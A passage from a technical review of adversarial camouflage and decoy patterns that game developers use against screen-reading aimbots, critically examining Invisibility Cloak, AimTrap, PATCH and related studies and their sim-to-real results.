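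A good result in the engine can also depend on the view. Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues put three published textures and one of their own on the same car in Unreal Engine 5.7 and tested them on DETR. They had optimised their own texture against DETR from a single raised viewpoint. RAUCA is a later camouflage whose makers simulated different kinds of weather. The figures are mAP for the car at noon in clear weather:

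| Texture | Fixed camera in front | Flyover | Close orbit | Wide orbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal paint | 100% | 89% | 94% | 100% |
| Random noise | 96% | 64% | 70% | 95% |
| CAMOU | 100% | 76% | 70% | 97% |
| FCA | 53% | 82% | 76% | 86% |
| RAUCA | 20% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| Their own | 33% | 78% | 76% | 95% |

From the raised viewpoint used to make it, the study's own texture reduced mAP to zero in all nine weather and lighting conditions, a result described as weather-invariant suppression. But random noise also reduced mAP to 10% or less in five of the nine, including dusk, night and heavy rain. Almost any busy texture would have hidden the car in those five conditions, so they reveal little about the optimisation. Once the camera moved, only RAUCA consistently beat random noise.

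### From simulator to street

A game developer can test a pattern entirely in the engine, because a visual aimbot receives the image the engine renders. Anyone who uses a simulator to judge a printed pattern also needs to know whether the result holds outdoors.

ACTIVE has the most encouraging figures on whether simulator results carry over to physical objects. Suryanto and colleagues 3D-printed two Tesla models at a tenth of full size, one plain and one wrapped in their pattern. Average precision for the wrapped car was 8.75% with YOLOv3 and 48.75% with YOLOv7, compared with 90.83% and 95.00% for the plain one. In the simulator, the pattern gave 22.55% and 41.55%. The pattern therefore had a large effect on both detectors in both settings, though a smaller one on YOLOv7. However, they did not test a model car with a random pattern, and a toy-sized car does not reproduce the distances, reflections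 or weather of a road. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used even smaller cars, at 1:24. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) showed that a full-size test is possible by covering a real Audi with a printed camouflage.

Tests on robots also show that attacks lose effect between simulation and the physical world, but the size of the loss varies. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) reports only a slight loss for textured objects that were optimised in simulation under randomly varied lighting and then tested on a real robot. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) reports a larger gap between simulated and physical attacks, and attributes it to clutter, noise, motion blur and stronger perspective distortion in the real scenes.

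*Mind the Gap!* goes too far in concluding that developers could reliably test driving networks against adversarial attacks in simulation alone. In its comparison, no attack did more harm on real images than on simulated ones. But in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026), the simulator caught only 67% of the perturbations that made a physical robot fail. Another 28 perturbations looked harmless in simulation but sent the robot out of bounds. The driving networks in *Mind the Gap!* also failed more often on the physical car than in the simulator when the images had ordinary defects instead of adversarial changes. Simulation can therefore overstate the effect of an attacker's pattern and still miss failures that happen on the road.

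## Hiding players from cheating software that reads the screen

In online shooter games, a cheater runs the detector and the game's developer makes the pattern meant to defeat it, which reverses the usual roles. The detector is part of a visual aimbot, a program that finds opponents on the screen and aims at them. The pattern doesn't have to survive printing or a camera, but the developer rarely knows which detector a cheat uses, the cheat's maker can retrain the detector, and honest players still have to see their opponents.

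### How a visual aimbot works

A visual aimbot repeats the same steps many times a second. It captures the game's picture, usually only a square around the crosshair, and runs an object detector on it. It then picks one of the detected players, works out how far the target is from the crosshair, moves the mouse by that amount and often fires. For example, if an opponent's head is 40 pixels to the right of the crosshair and 10 pixels above it, the aimbot needs only those two numbers to aim.

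The small square keeps the detector fast and stops the aim from jumping between opponents. *Invisibility Cloak* (Sun, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes 320 by 320 pixels as typical. Wang, Zhang and colleagues ran the same open-source aimbot with a square of 640 by 640 pixels in *Shoot the Honey, Cloak the Player* (2026).

Cheat makers can use public models such as YOLOv5 instead of training their own detector, because these models already recognise people and most shooters have human-looking characters. Some aimbots smooth the mouse movement so that it looks more like a person's.

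### Why anti-cheat software misses it

An older kind of aimbot reads opponents' positions from the game's memory, so most anti-cheat software looks for programs that read or change that memory. Call of Duty, for example, uses a driver with high-level access to the PC to check software that tries to interact with or manipulate the game. Its newer protections also detect external hardware that reads the computer's memory directly. A visual aimbot works from the picture on the screen, which the game has to display for anyone to play, and doesn't read or change the game's memory.

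The cheat can run on a different computer from the game. *Fake Aim*, a news item about an early visual aimbot, describes a video capture card that sent the game's picture to a second computer running a YOLO detector. An adapter turned the detector's output into controller commands, so there was no cheating program to find on the gaming machine. In cloud gaming, the game runs on a company's servers and the player receives only video. Cheaters therefore can't access the game's memory, but visual aimbots still work.

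Developers can also look for suspicious play, but a visual aimbot reacts only to opponents the player could see too, so it can't be detected by checking for players who track opponents through walls. Sun and colleagues warn that judging players by their behaviour can also lead to very good players being accused of cheating.

Some developers catch these cheats. Kicevski (2026), in *NBA 2K27 Begins Banning Players for AI-Assisted Vision Cheats*, reports that the basketball game has started permanently banning players who use them, with new bans every 48 hours. But Call of Duty's developers say AI cheats are getting harder for traditional anti-cheat software to find because they run outside the game, according to PlayGround.ru's *В Call of Duty предупреждают*. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Internet Gaming Firms Move to Thwart AI-Distilled Cheating Ecosystems* (2026) puts China's video game black market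 at more than 10 billion yuan (about $1.38 billion), a figure that isn't limited to visual cheats.

### A visible patch on each character

A developer can put a pattern on a patch that each character wears, across the whole finished frame, or in the texture of the character's model. In *Validating the Effectiveness of Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection to Combat Cheats*, Matsuhira, Hattori and Sunayama (2024) put an adversarial patch on every enemy character. They measured how often the characters then escaped detection by cheats based on YOLOv5, and used a questionnaire to assess how visible the patches were.

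A patch allows strong changes to the area it covers, moves with the character and needs no extra computation during play. Its main weakness is probably its small size on the screen when the character is far away. A patch on the chest also disappears from view when the character turns round, as a patch on real clothing does.

The patch also changes how the game looks. A garish square might make opponents easier for people to spot, which would spoil any game in which players are supposed to hide.

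### A faint change to every frame

Sun and colleagues' system, also called Invisibility Cloak, instead adds a bounded perturbation to a frame after the game has drawn it and before it reaches the screen. It has two parts, one computed in advance and the other during play.

The first part is a universal perturbation, a single fixed pattern that the system adds to every frame. An ordinary bounded perturbation suits one image, but this one has to work wherever the opponents happen to be standing beneath it. Sun and colleagues therefore optimised it over many screenshots, with different maps, smoke and numbers of players. They used ten YOLOv5 models as surrogates and minimised

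L = −Σ log(1 − s)

where s is a box's confidence score and the sum covers every candidate box from every surrogate. A box with a confidence of 0.9 adds 2.30 to the loss, one at 0.4 adds 0.51 and one at 0.05 adds 0.05. The optimisation therefore works hardest on the boxes that an aimbot would use, but doesn't ignore the others. After each step, it limits the change to any pixel to 8 or 16 brightness levels out of 256.

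The second part refines this pattern for particular frames:

1. Take a frame from the game and add the universal perturbation.
2. Run a small surrogate detector on it. If no box scores 0.4 or more, leave the pattern as it is.
3. Otherwise, adjust the pattern by gradient descent on this frame alone, starting from the universal version and stopping after about five steps.

Starting from the universal version saves time. With YOLOv5n, the smallest standard YOLOv5 model, as the surrogate, refinement on Counter-Strike 2 frames took an average of 1.51 detector runs, compared with 2.17 from a random start. The system still can't refine every frame of a fast game, so it refines some at intervals and uses the universal version for the rest.

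A capture card doesn't bypass the system, because it receives the altered picture. But on a home PC, a cheater might try to switch the system off or capture frames before it alters them. Sun and colleagues suggest running it in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that other software on the computer can't alter. For cloud games, it can run on the server.

### Known and unknown detectors

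For their tests, Sun and colleagues collected 72,150 frames from real matches in two shooters, 14,820 from Counter-Strike 2 and 57,330 from CrossFire. They cropped each frame to 320 by 320 pixels and kept only frames in which a visual aimbot had recognised a player.

Against known detectors, the method hardly ever failed. It hid the players from three YOLOv5 models in 100% of frames in both games, and from NanoDet-Plus-m, a small detector of a different design, in 99.1% and 100%. Random noise managed between 1.3% and 27.9%. But these results appear to be white-box, with the refinement step using the same model as the cheat. Success was much lower when the refinement used YOLOv5n and the cheat used something else:

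| Cheat's detector | Counter-Strike 2 | CrossFire |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5n (the surrogate) | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| YOLOv5s | 65.9% | 72.6% |
| YOLOv5m | 49.8% | 70.8% |
| NanoDet | 46.8% | 66.3% |
| YOLOv8n | 45.8% | 46.4% |
| YOLOv3n | 32.8% | 57.5% |
| RTMDet | 22.9% | 46.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | 14.0% | 12.6% |

The 14.0% for Faster R-CNN may be no better than noise, since noise reached 17.9% against NanoDet-Plus-m in the same game. Sun and colleagues say the results on Faster R-CNN, RTMDet and NanoDet are weak because these detectors are "anchor-free", meaning they don't start from preset box shapes. But Faster R-CNN does use preset boxes, so this can't explain its result.

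Faster R-CNN is slow for an aimbot, though. The result for YOLOv8n is more worrying because that model is small and fast, and a cheat maker could easily switch to it. At 60 frames a second, a pattern that works in 45.8% of frames still leaves about 32 frames each second in which the aimbot can find its target.

Success also varied by map, from 43.3% on one Counter-Strike 2 map to 97.8% on another, with YOLOv5n as the surrogate and a large YOLOv5 model as the cheat. Some of the reported figures are inconsistent. For YOLOv5s in Counter-Strike 2, the table gives 65.9%, while a separate comparison with the same surrogate gives 85.5%.

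Sun and colleagues reply that the pattern doesn't have to work in every frame, because a less reliable aimbot will deter cheaters. In their survey, only 9.3% of respondents would keep using a visual aimbot that succeeded less than 70% of the time. But the answer options, shown in their conference slides, described how often the aimbot aims at enemies, not the share of frames in which it detects them. An aimbot that detects an opponent in every second frame might still aim at nearly every opponent, so the survey doesn't show that 45.8% would be enough to deter cheaters.

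### The match test

The most striking result comes from a test on whole matches. Sun and colleagues took one video of each game, added the universal perturbation without any refinement, and ran the open-source aimbot on the footage:

| | Length | Detections without the pattern | Detections with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-Strike 2 | 39.5 minutes | 3,860 | 5 |
| CrossFire | 29.4 minutes | 2,394 | 2 |

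The aimbot's attempts to aim fell just as sharply, from 3,549 to 5 and from 2,197 to 2. The footage was not part of the earlier dataset, which makes the result more convincing.

The system was run on recorded video from both games, though the paper's abstract describes this as deploying it "online". In live play, the aimbot moves the view. If it detects an opponent once and turns towards them, the opponent appears in a different part of the screen, under a different part of the pattern, and the aimbot has another chance to detect them. A recording plays the same way whatever the aimbot does.

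The test favoured the pattern in two other ways. The aimbot used YOLOv5, the model family Sun and colleagues had used to compute the pattern, and they had picked the most effective of several universal perturbations. The test therefore shows that a precomputed pattern can almost completely stop a well-known cheat running on known models, but not how the pattern would perform against a different detector.

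### A changed texture on the player model

AimTrap, a system by Wang and colleagues, puts the pattern in the character's texture. They optimise each texture through a differentiable renderer, averaging over distance, angle, lighting and background, and keep every texel close to its original value. The game then loads the finished texture like any other. AimTrap also puts decoys on walls to identify cheaters, but the camouflage works independently of them.

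The tests used four soldier-like characters generated by an AI tool, two male and two female, each with ten camouflage textures. The textures were computed on YOLOv5n and tested mainly on YOLOv5s, using 1,280 random views per texture. The detector's average confidence fell from 62.3% to 16.0%. At a threshold of 0.4, the characters evaded detection in 85.1% of views.

The average hides a large drop with distance. These are the evasion rates by angle, where 0° means that the character faces the camera. Distances are in the renderer's own units:

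| Angle | Distance 0.8 to 1.0 | Distance 1.0 to 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| −60° to −45° | 99.2% | 81.2% |
| −45° to −30° | 94.4% | 83.1% |
| −30° to −15° | 95.4% | 82.3% |
| −15° to 0° | 94.7% | 70.9% |
| 0° to 15° | 91.7% | 78.2% |
| 15° to 30° | 92.1% | 82.5% |
| 30° to 45° | 88.2% | 72.4% |
| 45° to 60° | 66.7% | 39.1% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the weakest result, 39.1%, to the long distance and wide angle, which leave less of the texture in view. But the same distance and an equally wide angle on the other side gave 81.2%, so something else must matter too. The detector's average confidence for unaltered characters was higher from the side with the weaker result, at 76% compared with 62% from the other. The characters hold a rifle across the chest, so perhaps their outline, which a texture can't change, is clearer from that side.

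From close up at −60° to −45°, the detector's average confidence in the unaltered characters was only 36%, already below the threshold. Many of those characters would have evaded detection in their normal textures, so the 99.2% overstates the camouflage's effect. Wang and colleagues give no evasion rates for the original textures or for random ones.

The range of distances is also very narrow for a shooter. The farthest view is only one and a half times as far away as the nearest, whereas in a real match one opponent might be ten or twenty times as far away as another. Even within this narrow range, the average of the eight evasion rates falls from 90% in the nearer band to 74% in the farther one. The test views show the character only from the front and from almost level height.

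Wang and colleagues used Counter-Strike 2 matches to test the decoys, but their camouflage results appear to come from PyTorch3D, the same simple renderer they used to compute the textures. When Meloni and colleagues moved objects from PyTorch3D to Unity, their patterns lost much of their effect, so 85.1% is probably too high for a real game.

### The dispute over speed

Wang and colleagues argue that altering every frame is too slow for shooters. They put the speed of Invisibility Cloak at 21 to 77 frames per second on an RTX 4090, a very fast graphics card, and estimate 9 to 34 on the more ordinary RTX 3060. Competitive players typically play at 144 to 360 frames per second. An earlier system by Nhu and colleagues (2023) took 8.5 seconds per frame.

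Sun and colleagues had already answered this objection in their paper. Their figures measure how fast the system makes refined patterns, not how fast the game runs. They compute the universal pattern in advance, so every frame can have at least that protection with almost no delay. If a game runs at 240 frames per second and the system makes refined patterns for 60 of them, the other 180 still carry the universal pattern.

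Sun and colleagues are right on this point, and comparing their figures with a game's frame rate is misleading. But the reply doesn't show how much the system would slow a game down. On a home PC, the surrogate detector would normally share the graphics card with the game, and Sun and colleagues don't report the game's frame rate with refinement running. Their speeds are also for a square of 320 by 320 pixels, about 5% of a standard 1920 by 1080 screen. An aimbot that captures 640 by 640 pixels would cover four times that area.

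A developer could avoid this drawback by using only the universal pattern, as in the match test, but would lose the refinement, which is meant to help in scenes where the universal pattern works poorly.

A texture adds no work per frame because it only replaces one image file with another, and Wang and colleagues measured no loss of speed. Computing a camouflage texture takes about 75 seconds on a server, and each file is about 7.5 megabytes. They estimate that Counter-Strike 2 has around 90,000 matches in progress at a time. Making a new texture for each match would take a single machine about 78 days, but if 1,000 matches shared each texture, it would take less than two hours.

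### When the cheat maker retrains

A cheat maker who notices that an aimbot has stopped working can take screenshots with the pattern in them, label the players, and use the screenshots for adversarial training.

Sun and colleagues trained the cheat's detector, YOLOv5n, first on ordinary frames from the two games and then on altered ones. They gave it 20% of their dataset because they assumed a cheater would have fewer examples than the developer. In Counter-Strike 2, the pattern's success rate fell from 100% to 81.7% with a limit of 8 brightness levels, and from 100% to 86.0% with a limit of 16. In CrossFire it stayed at 100%, which they attribute to the game's simpler scenes.

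The drop was only 18 points, but the developer had a large advantage in this test because its surrogate, a YOLOv5n model trained on the same games, was nearly the same as the cheat's detector. A cheat maker who both retrained and switched to YOLOv8n, against which the defence's success rate was only 45.8% even without retraining, would probably do much better. Sun and colleagues accept that more examples and better-targeted training could make their defence vulnerable.

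Simpler countermeasures had less effect. Adding random noise to the altered frames reduced the success rate to between 90.5% and 98.6% against the three YOLOv5 models, though it fell to 78.0% against NanoDet-Plus-m in Counter-Strike 2. A cheater can also lower the detector's confidence threshold, but this produces more false targets. Because the universal pattern is fixed, someone with enough frames could in principle estimate and subtract it. This is presumably one reason Sun and colleagues recommend updating it regularly and using different patterns for different maps.

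Wang and colleagues build this kind of change into AimTrap. The server makes a large pool of textures from different random starting points and picks some at random for each match. The player's computer holds them only in memory and deletes them afterwards, so cheat makers can't copy the files. It also checks that nobody has tampered with the character models.

These measures make it harder to prepare for one particular texture, but a cheater can still collect screenshots of the textures over hundreds of matches. A detector retrained on enough of them might learn to find players despite any texture in the pool, especially since every texture comes from the same surrogate and method. Wang and colleagues did not test the camouflage against a retrained aimbot, so there is no figure to compare with the 81.7%.

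The developer can respond by computing new patterns against the retrained cheat. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, new patches still considerably impaired detection after each round of retraining. If the same happens in games, neither side would win permanently, and much would depend on how quickly the developer can get a copy of each new cheat. Getting a copy is easy for an open-source aimbot and harder for one sold privately.

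### Whether honest players see opponents less well

A pattern that hides opponents from an aimbot is no use if it also hides them from people. Both teams used questionnaires to check this:

| | Invisibility Cloak | AimTrap |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 122 | 113 |
| Experience | 80% had played shooters | 56% had over 1,000 hours in shooters, 6% had none |
| Could people identify the altered version? | 47.87% correct (guessing: 50%) | Most answered that neither target was altered |
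| Did it look natural? | Ratings closely matched those for unaltered frames | Most found both versions equally natural |

In the Invisibility Cloak survey, participants compared two game images and chose the more realistic one. They did no better than chance, and on a harder task they scored 23.77%, where guessing would give 25%. These results are good evidence that the change is hard to notice in a still picture. The survey is more informative than structural similarity, which was only 0.71 to 0.75 for the altered frames, lower than for the random noise.

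Still pictures don't show two effects that could matter during play. A fixed pattern stays in place on the screen while the scene moves behind it, like dirt on a window. The system also alternates between universal and refined patterns, which could cause a slight flicker. A texture avoids both problems because it moves with the character.

In the AimTrap survey, which addressed the practical question more directly, participants said the camouflage did not make characters harder to see. But this was their opinion, and noticing an opponent a tenth of a second late can decide a fight without either player realizing it. Neither team measured how quickly or accurately people shot at altered characters. A better test would have the same people play with and without the pattern, without telling them which was which, and compare their reaction times and hits, particularly at long range and in dark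 areas.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their changes to the screen may also affect other anti-cheat tools that look for cheating in the game's images. One example is the classifier that Jonnalagadda and colleagues built to spot cheating overlays. A developer who wanted to use it with the pattern would have to retrain it on altered frames.

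## Using decoy patterns to identify cheaters

Hiding players from a visual aimbot disrupts the cheat, but the cheater goes unpunished and can retrain the detector. A decoy pattern, also called a honeypot or honeytoken, can identify the cheater. The developer shows something that a detector mistakes for a player but a person does not, then checks who aims at it. A decoy also does not need to be as reliable as camouflage, because one that works only half the time can still expose a cheater after a handful of tries.

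A decoy can identify cheaters only if people don't mistake it for a player, so a realistic picture of a soldier is unsuitable. In *Activision Selling Aimbot Counter in Call of Duty Store, It's Claimed*, Taylor-Hill describes a video in which AI aimbots appear to target a spray sold in Call of Duty: Black Ops 7. The spray paints a dummy soldier on any flat surface. Taylor-Hill warns that nobody has verified the clip and that the shooters may be honest players reacting to a human shape. Even if the spray does confuse aimbots, shooting at it doesn't prove that a player is cheating.

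### Fake players that the game never draws

Game developers used decoys against the older aimbots that read the game's memory. *AimBot Detection* (2008), an add-on for Counter-Strike servers, let an administrator monitor a suspected player. Each time that player killed someone, the add-on placed an invisible computer-controlled character high above the victim's head. An aimbot that finds the character in memory aims at it, which an honest player has no reason to do.

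*Reversing Anti-Cheat's Detection-Generation Cycle With Configurable Hallucinations* (Durst and Taylor, 2023) reports that Counter-Strike add-ons of this kind stopped working once cheat makers recognised their fixed behaviour. Durst and Taylor built a more flexible version for Activision, the publisher of Call of Duty. In each frame, the server works out every player's position and sends the positions to the players' computers in a snapshot. The new system copies a real player's entry into an empty slot in the snapshot and changes the copy's position or angle. The fake player has all the properties of a real one in memory, but it isn't in the server's own record of the match, so it can't get in anyone's way.

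Durst and Taylor tested the fake players on three popular cheating programs, and every feature they could test treated them as real, though only two of the programs had a working aimbot. In the *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Progress Report* (2023), Call of Duty's developers announced that they were using these fake players to distract cheaters they had already identified, and secretly placing them near suspected players to see who reacts.

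Decoys are meant to swap the jobs of the developer and the cheat maker. Normally the developer has to recognise a cheat's behaviour, which the cheat maker can change with a few lines of code. With decoys, the developer can change the decoys, and the cheat maker has to recognise them. This helps the developer only if making a convincing decoy is easier than spotting one. Durst and Taylor believe it is, based on their experience of designing bots and catching cheaters, but they give no measurements.

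These fake players can't work against a visual aimbot because they never appear on the screen. Durst and Taylor required this, since honest players would otherwise react to the fakes. A decoy for a visual aimbot has to be on the screen, where honest players can see it too.

### Decoys drawn over the picture

*Detecting Aimbot Cheaters in MOGs* (multiplayer online games), by Shaikh, Ni and Dacier (2026), presents PATCH, which draws small decoys on the same layer of the screen as the ammunition counter and other displays. The server chooses where and when each decoy appears, and each one lasts 100 milliseconds. Many aimbots fire automatically as well as aim. If a player's shots repeatedly follow the decoys around the screen, the server can infer that the player is using an aimbot.

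The optimisation works like the one for hiding people, but in the opposite direction. Each decoy starts as random colours and appears at a random position in pictures from the game. The optimiser minimises

L = −(1/100) · Σ Sᵢ

where the sum covers the 100 highest raw scores for "player" anywhere in the picture. A lower loss therefore means higher scores.

Shaikh and colleagues tested PATCH in an open-source game built on Unreal Engine. They played the cheat maker's part too, training the detector YOLO11m on 900 labelled pictures of the game. They then made 100 decoys in each of five sizes and showed them on the screen while the aimbot was running. These are the F1 scores on that detector and on two newer ones that had played no part in making the decoys:

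| Decoy size | YOLO11m | YOLO12m | YOLO26m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 by 10 pixels | 57.1% | 21% | 46% |
| 20 by 20 | 97–99% | 69% | 48% |
| 25 by 25 | 97–99% | 85% | 71% |
| 30 by 30 | 97–99% | 92% | 90% |

Larger decoys generally transferred better, though results dipped at 20 by 20 pixels on YOLO12m. Shaikh and colleagues suspect that poor optimisation caused the dip. At 15 by 15 pixels, F1 was 93.4% on YOLO11m and about 84% on YOLO12m. With decoys of that size, F1 was about 92% whether the aimbot ran on the gaming computer or on a second computer that received the picture through a capture card.

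F1 combines recall, which is the share of decoys that worked, with precision. It is therefore different from that share, although Shaikh and colleagues sometimes call it the detection rate. If the detector reported only decoys, precision would be 1, and F1 scores of 57.1% and 93.4% would mean that 40% and 88% of the decoys worked, respectively. These are the lowest shares that fit the results, because lower precision would require higher recall to give the same F1.

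The results also cover only selected decoys. Shaikh and colleagues generated decoys until they had 100 per size that the detector reported with at least 75% confidence, and they don't report how many they discarded. A developer can do the same, so this doesn't make the remaining decoys less useful, but the scores don't show how often the method produces a working decoy. The selection also makes the result for the smallest size more worrying, because many decoys that had passed the 75% test evidently failed in the running game.

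### Pixels on the screen and pixels in the detector

The sizes in the table are those the detector receives, and the decoys are larger on the screen. YOLO detectors usually shrink a frame so that its longer side measures 640 pixels. A frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels shrinks by a factor of 1920 / 640 = 3, to 640 by 360, and the software then pads it to a square. To reach the detector at 10 by 10 pixels, the decoy has to cover 30 by 30 pixels on the screen. The general rule is

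size on screen = size in detector × longer side of screen / 640

On a 3440 by 1440 pixel screen, the factor is 5.375, so the same decoy should measure 53.75 pixels. The game must round this to whole pixels, but F1 was similar at all three screen sizes tested, so small rounding errors evidently do little harm.

The decoys that transferred best measure 30 by 30 pixels and cover 90 by 90 pixels on an ordinary screen. On a 24-inch monitor, each one is a brightly coloured square about 2.5 centimetres across.

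This calculation assumes that the aimbot captures the whole screen, but many capture only a square around the crosshair. A square of 640 by 640 pixels needs no shrinking, so the decoy would reach the detector at three times its intended size. The square also covers about 5% to 20% of an ordinary screen, so a decoy at a random position would usually fall outside it. The developer could draw decoys of several sizes close to the crosshair, but honest players look there too and might notice them.

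### The Fortnite test and the missing honest players

To test decoys on a commercial game, Shaikh and colleagues used an open-source aimbot with a YOLO12 model and collected 1,000 pictures of Fortnite. They computed decoys on 800 pictures and tested them on the other 200. A trial succeeded if the detector put an accurate box on the decoy with at least 75% confidence. On average, this happened in 83.1% of pictures for decoys of 25 by 25 pixels and 89.3% for decoys of 30 by 30. No smaller decoys passed the 75% test during generation, even after several attempts, including those of the 15-pixel size that had worked well in the Unreal game.

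Shaikh and colleagues measured these percentages on still pictures, using the same model they had used to make the decoys. They also tried decoys in live play, drawing them over the game with separate software because they couldn't change Fortnite itself. In one example, raising the confidence threshold to 0.75 removed the box around a real opponent but not the one around the decoy.

Shaikh and colleagues state that the method doesn't spoil the game for honest players, but they didn't test it with any, ask players about it, or measure how anyone reacted to the flashes. A tenth of a second is long enough to notice a bright square. A player might glance at it or even shoot at it, though nobody knows how often this would happen.

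They also didn't test whether a server could tell a cheater from an honest player, only whether the detector put a box on the decoy. Identifying cheaters is complicated in a first-person shooter because the decoy stays at a fixed place on the screen. If it appears 200 pixels to the right of the crosshair, it stays there however far the aimbot turns. The crosshair never reaches the decoy, so the server would have to look for a turn of the right size and direction just after the decoy appeared.

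Shaikh and colleagues argue that even a 60% success rate is enough, because a few shots at different decoys would expose the cheater. This is plausible, since if each of ten decoys had an independent 60% chance of drawing a shot, a cheater would shoot at three or more of them 98.8% of the time. But judging whether a player is cheating also depends on how often honest players happen to fire in the same direction, and Shaikh and colleagues do not report that rate.

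Shaikh and colleagues say the server receives no information if the aimbot aims but leaves the firing to the player. For that case, they propose flooding the screen with decoys until the cheat becomes unusable. In many shooters, though, the server already records where each player is looking, so it could check for turns toward decoys as well as shots at them. Flooding is also risky if the suspect is innocent. Call of Duty's developers had already dropped one visible countermeasure, which slowed down detected cheaters, because seeing this could distract other players.

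### Decoys in the walls

A decoy can also be part of a wall's texture in the game, where it stays in one place and the crosshair can settle on it. AdvMap, a 2025 system described by Wang and colleagues, puts decoys on the flat surfaces of a map to draw an aimbot's fire. Like other textures, they take almost no computing power to display. AdvMap can't cover curved objects or character models, and it isn't designed to identify the cheater.

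Shaikh and colleagues tried putting their decoys on objects in the game world before settling on the screen overlay. They found that perspective, lighting, texture compression and distance all altered the patterns, which made the results unreliable. Wang and colleagues' AimTrap, which also camouflages player models, does put decoys in wall textures, and they worked in Counter-Strike 2.

Shaikh and colleagues optimised their decoy, a small square, by pasting it into finished pictures at varying positions, which did not prepare it for slanted views or shadows. Wang and colleagues optimised theirs in the same way as their player textures, over many simulated distances, angles and lighting conditions. Each of their decoys is a wall texture of 640 by 640 pixels, so it also has far more room for detail that survives shrinking. The failure that Shaikh and colleagues report is therefore weak evidence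 about wall decoys in general.

AimTrap's loss has two parts. The first rewards a single strong detection:

L_rank = a · max(0, m − (p₁ − p₂)) + b · (1 − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the highest confidence score of any box, p₂ is the highest score among boxes that don't overlap that one, m is the desired gap between the two scores, and a and b are weights. Suppose that m is 0.5 and both weights are 1. If the scores are 0.8 and 0.6, the gap is only 0.2 and the loss is 0.3 + 0.04 = 0.34. If the second score falls to 0.1, the gap exceeds m and the loss is 0.04. Without this term, one wall might produce several false players, and the aimbot might jump between them.

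The second part keeps the box the right shape:

L_geo = μ · |w − w\*| + ν · |h − h\*|

where w and h are the box's width and height as fractions of a reference size, w\* and h\* are the intended values, and μ and ν are weights. A box that changes shape as the player moves would also move the point at which the aimbot aims. The total loss is a weighted sum of L_rank and L_geo.

Wang and colleagues made ten decoys for each of 24 official Counter-Strike 2 textures and rendered each decoy from 512 random views. They counted a view as a success if the decoy was the aimbot's most confident detection and scored at least 0.4, which happened in 96.9% of views. Decoys on sand walls worked every time, while those on concrete were the least effective at 93.3%. The decoys' average structural similarity to the original textures was 0.71, so the changes are not tiny, but most people in the questionnaire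 didn't report a human-like figure on the wall.

Wang and colleagues computed the decoys on YOLOv5n, and success fell steadily as the aimbot's model got larger:

| Aimbot's detector | Decoy success | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5n (the surrogate) | 100.0% | 94.9% |
| YOLOv5s | 96.9% | 79.3% |
| YOLOv5m | 85.5% | 67.1% |
| YOLOv5l | 58.8% | 42.9% |

All four models belong to one family from 2020. The aimbot in the Fortnite test used YOLO12, and Wang and colleagues don't report any results on a model that new. On YOLOv5l the average confidence is barely above the 0.4 threshold, so a cheater could avoid many of the decoys by raising the threshold slightly, though the aimbot would then fail to detect some real players.

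### From aim to verdict

AimTrap looks for cheaters after the match, in the replay file. Counter-Strike 2 records each player's position and view direction 64 times a second, so the system needs no extra software on the player's computer. It works in four steps:

1. Keep only the moments when the player was at a suitable distance from a decoy, saw it from a reasonable angle and aimed inside a box slightly larger than the decoy.
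2. Group moments that are close together in time, ignoring groups with less than about half a second of aiming. Each remaining group is one interaction.
3. Give the path of the player's aim across the wall to a small neural network, which labels it as normal or as an aimbot's.
4. Flag the player if at least T interactions in the match look like an aimbot's.

The network has learned to distinguish an aimbot's aim, which converges on the decoy and stays there, from an honest player's, which usually passes across the decoy or rests at an unrelated point. Wang and colleagues trained and tested it on 3,074 recorded aim paths. In the test set of 462 paths, it misclassified 7 of the 265 from honest players as cheating (2.64%) and missed 2 of the 197 from the aimbot.

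They then paid 20 people, from beginners to veterans, to play two matches each on a custom map with 16 decoys, one honestly and one with the aimbot. A threshold of T = 3 classified all 40 matches correctly. The network misclassified one of the 306 interactions in the honest matches, and it labelled 202 of the 325 interactions (62%) in the cheating matches as an aimbot's.

Those 202 lock-ons are the most important result in the study because they measure actual aiming in a commercial game, while the 96.9% measures only detections in PyTorch3D images. The contrast with the honest matches, 62% against 0.3%, is strong evidence that wall decoys can still work in a real game engine and move a real aimbot's crosshair.

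The drop from 96.9% to 62% partly reflects harder viewing conditions in the live matches. Step 1 is designed to include distant and slanted views, in which the aimbot may not detect the decoy at all. The rendered tests varied the distance by only half and the angle by up to 20 degrees from head-on. In the live matches, a qualifying player could be almost nine times as far away as the nearest permitted position and up to 60 degrees to the side.

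Some of the 202 may have another cause. If a real opponent ran in front of a decoy, the aimbot might have locked on to the opponent, and its aim could have moved across the wall much as it would when following the decoy. Repeating the cheating matches with ordinary walls would have shown how often that happens. This hardly matters for catching cheaters, but it does affect how much of the result can be attributed to the decoys.

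Wang and colleagues also ran XGuardian, an earlier system that classifies players by how they aim, on the same matches. It detected cheating in 3 of the 20 cheating matches, wrongly flagged 3 honest ones and failed to process 8 of the 40 matches. The comparison favours AimTrap, whose network was trained on recordings of the same aimbot on the same map. XGuardian had no such training, and Wang and colleagues had to adapt it to their replay files.

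### How a cheat maker might respond

Neither team tested its decoys on a cheat designed to avoid them. The obvious way to build one is to collect pictures of the decoys and retrain the cheat's detector to ignore them. AimTrap keeps changing its decoys, as it does the player textures, and each new decoy takes only about 12 seconds to compute and requires sending only 0.83 megabytes. But a detector might still learn what the decoys have in common and ignore new ones too.

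A cheat maker could also change the rules for aiming without changing the detector. An aimbot that waits until it has seen a target for 150 milliseconds would ignore every PATCH decoy, but it would also react more slowly to real players. To avoid wall decoys, the aimbot could ignore anything that never moves relative to its surroundings, though it would then also ignore opponents who stand still.

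The simplest way to evade both systems, which takes no new software skills, is to set the aimbot to act only while a key is held down and to press the key only on seeing an opponent. The decoys would then work mainly when a real opponent is also in view. In Wang and colleagues' live test, the cheating players still triggered at least five lock-ons per match, but a cheater who knew about the decoys could probably reduce that number.

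### How often an honest player would be accused

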